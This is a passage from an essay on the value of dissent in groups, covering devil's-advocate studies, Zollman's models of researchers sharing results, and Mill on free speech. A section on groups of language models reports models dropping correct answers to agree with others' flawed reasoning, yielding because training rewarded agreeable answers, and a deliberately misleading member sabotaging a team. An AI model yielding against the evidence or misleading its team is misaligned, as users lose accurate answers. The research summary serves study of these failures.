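The "sincere" critic was also following a script, so her effect depended on listeners thinking she was speaking freely. A ruler who wants criticism only from ministers whose duty is to provide it may therefore pay less attention to the faults they find, because he knows that finding faults is their job.

These experiments measured thoughts and proposals instead of correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, so an appointed critic is probably better than none. In a wider review, *Better Than Individuals?*, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) conclude that sincere dissent helps groups even when the dissenters are wrong and the group does not value them.

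### When sharing everything leads a group astray

Groups in the pilot experiment failed because they shared too little, but a group can also fail because its members learn each other's results too quickly.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They already know how well the old one works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Each researcher uses the treatment they think is better, so only the two who favor the new one test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but each test of it has a 40% chance of a bad result. If it were worse, the chance would be 60%.

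Both of the first tests go badly 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Each bad result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94, so two bad results reduce them to 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

| Researcher | Starting belief that the new treatment is better | After hearing both bad results | After seeing only their own result |
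|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone hears both results, all four return to the old treatment and never learn that they were wrong, but if D hears only her own result, she tries the new treatment again.

The same example shows how much this matters over many rounds. If a test points the right way with probability q, the chance that bad results will ever outnumber good ones by k is ((1 − q)/q)^k. When the four share everything, they give up once bad results lead by two, and the chance of that is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. Suppose instead that C and D work separately and report only when each has given up or become sure. C gives up once bad results lead by one (a 67% chance) and D once they lead by two (44%). The group loses the new treatment only if both give up, which has a 30% chance.

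| | Tests right 60% of the time | Tests right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share every result at once | 44% chance of losing the better treatment | 1.2% |
| Work separately, then report | 30% | 1.2% |

When they work separately, A and B keep giving their patients the worse treatment until the reports arrive. With more accurate tests, those patients would get the worse treatment for no benefit.

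Zollman simulated larger groups in which people saw the results of only some colleagues. Groups with fewer connections found the better treatment more often but took longer. However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that the advantage in accuracy depends on the problem being very hard. Zollman had assumed success rates of 50% and 50.1% for the two treatments. When Rosenstock et al. raised the better rate to 51% in groups of six, the advantage fell to about 2 percentage points, and at 53% it practically disappeared. They consider limiting communication bad advice in general, because real researchers seldom know which kind of problem they have.

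The more robust lesson is that a group facing a hard problem benefits if some members keep trying an option that the others have given up on. Zollman's 2025 review cites experiments with people that also found this. This finding supports tolerating stubborn minorities, but it does not justify censorship. A censor usually hides bad news about the policy the government has already chosen, which makes everyone abandon the alternatives sooner.

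### Groups of language models

Developers often have several language models discuss a problem before answering, and these groups make some of the same mistakes as human groups. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that debate sometimes made answers less accurate, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models frequently gave up a correct answer after reading another model's reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments rather than challenge them.

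Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave hidden-profile problems to groups of models, including GPT-4.1. The groups did worse than a single model that had all the information. The researchers also varied how cooperative or contradictory the models were. Cooperative models agreed too readily, but making them more contradictory made it harder for the groups to reach a decision.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu and colleagues found that teams of models did worse than their best member, even when the researchers told the team which member that was. The models tended to compromise between expert and inexpert opinions. This also made the teams harder to sabotage, because a member that deliberately misled the others could shift the team's answer only partway. Training models to hold out against a majority may therefore make it easier for one bad member to mislead them.

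Newer models may well handle these problems better. The results are also weak evidence of how people would behave, since a model may yield because its training rewarded agreeable answers, without anything like the embarrassment Asch's students felt.

### The costs of disagreement

The groups that disagreed about the pilot took 70% longer to decide. Such a delay matters little when an airline is hiring someone, but much more during an outbreak like the one in Wuhan. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that methods of keeping scientists' opinions diverse can also do harm by preventing quick agreement on a theory that works. Zollman adds that some of these methods are particularly likely to split a community into hostile camps. Using a different model, Zollman (2010) found in *Social structure and the effects of conformity* that conformity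 sometimes makes people's beliefs more reliable.

Dissent also reduces goodwill, as Nemeth acknowledges. MacBride (2015) reports advice from Lindred Greer, a Stanford professor of organisational behaviour, that a team's critic should be constructive and communicate carefully. This is sensible advice, but it would be a bad rule for the police to enforce, because people with the worst grievances are often the angriest.

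The experiments leave out much of what makes political dissent difficult. Their groups were small, nobody risked prison, and the students choosing a pilot all wanted the right answer. By contrast, an official who has profited from taking a farmer's land may already understand the farmer's complaint. Many political disputes also have no answer that a researcher can check. People can learn through discussion what a higher minimum wage would do to employment, but not how much a worker's pay should count against someone else's job. The case for letting people argue about such questions rests more on fairness and Mill's reasoning than on these experiments.

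### Which dissent the evidence supports protecting

The evidence is strongest for protecting people who report what they have seen themselves, before it is too late for those in charge to change the decision. This protection has to cover honest mistakes. In the pilot experiment, groups whose members disagreed and were all wrong succeeded nearly four times as often as groups whose members all agreed. A government that punished only false statements could have silenced everyone in the groups that disagreed, and could have punished Li Wenliang, who named the wrong disease.

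Asch's results are a reason to especially protect the first person to object, since others find it much easier to speak once someone else has. Nemeth's results suggest that official consultations and appointed critics are a poor replacement for people who object without being asked.

None of these experiments supports protecting deliberate lies. A group can learn from a critic who is wrong, because he has reasons and may reveal facts the others don't know. Someone who invents evidence adds false information to what the group knows, and someone paid to keep a dispute going will not stop when the evidence is clear.

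The experiments also don't show how to handle speech that might start a riot. Mill considered the circumstances as well as the opinion. He would let a newspaper print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow the authorities to punish someone who said it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.
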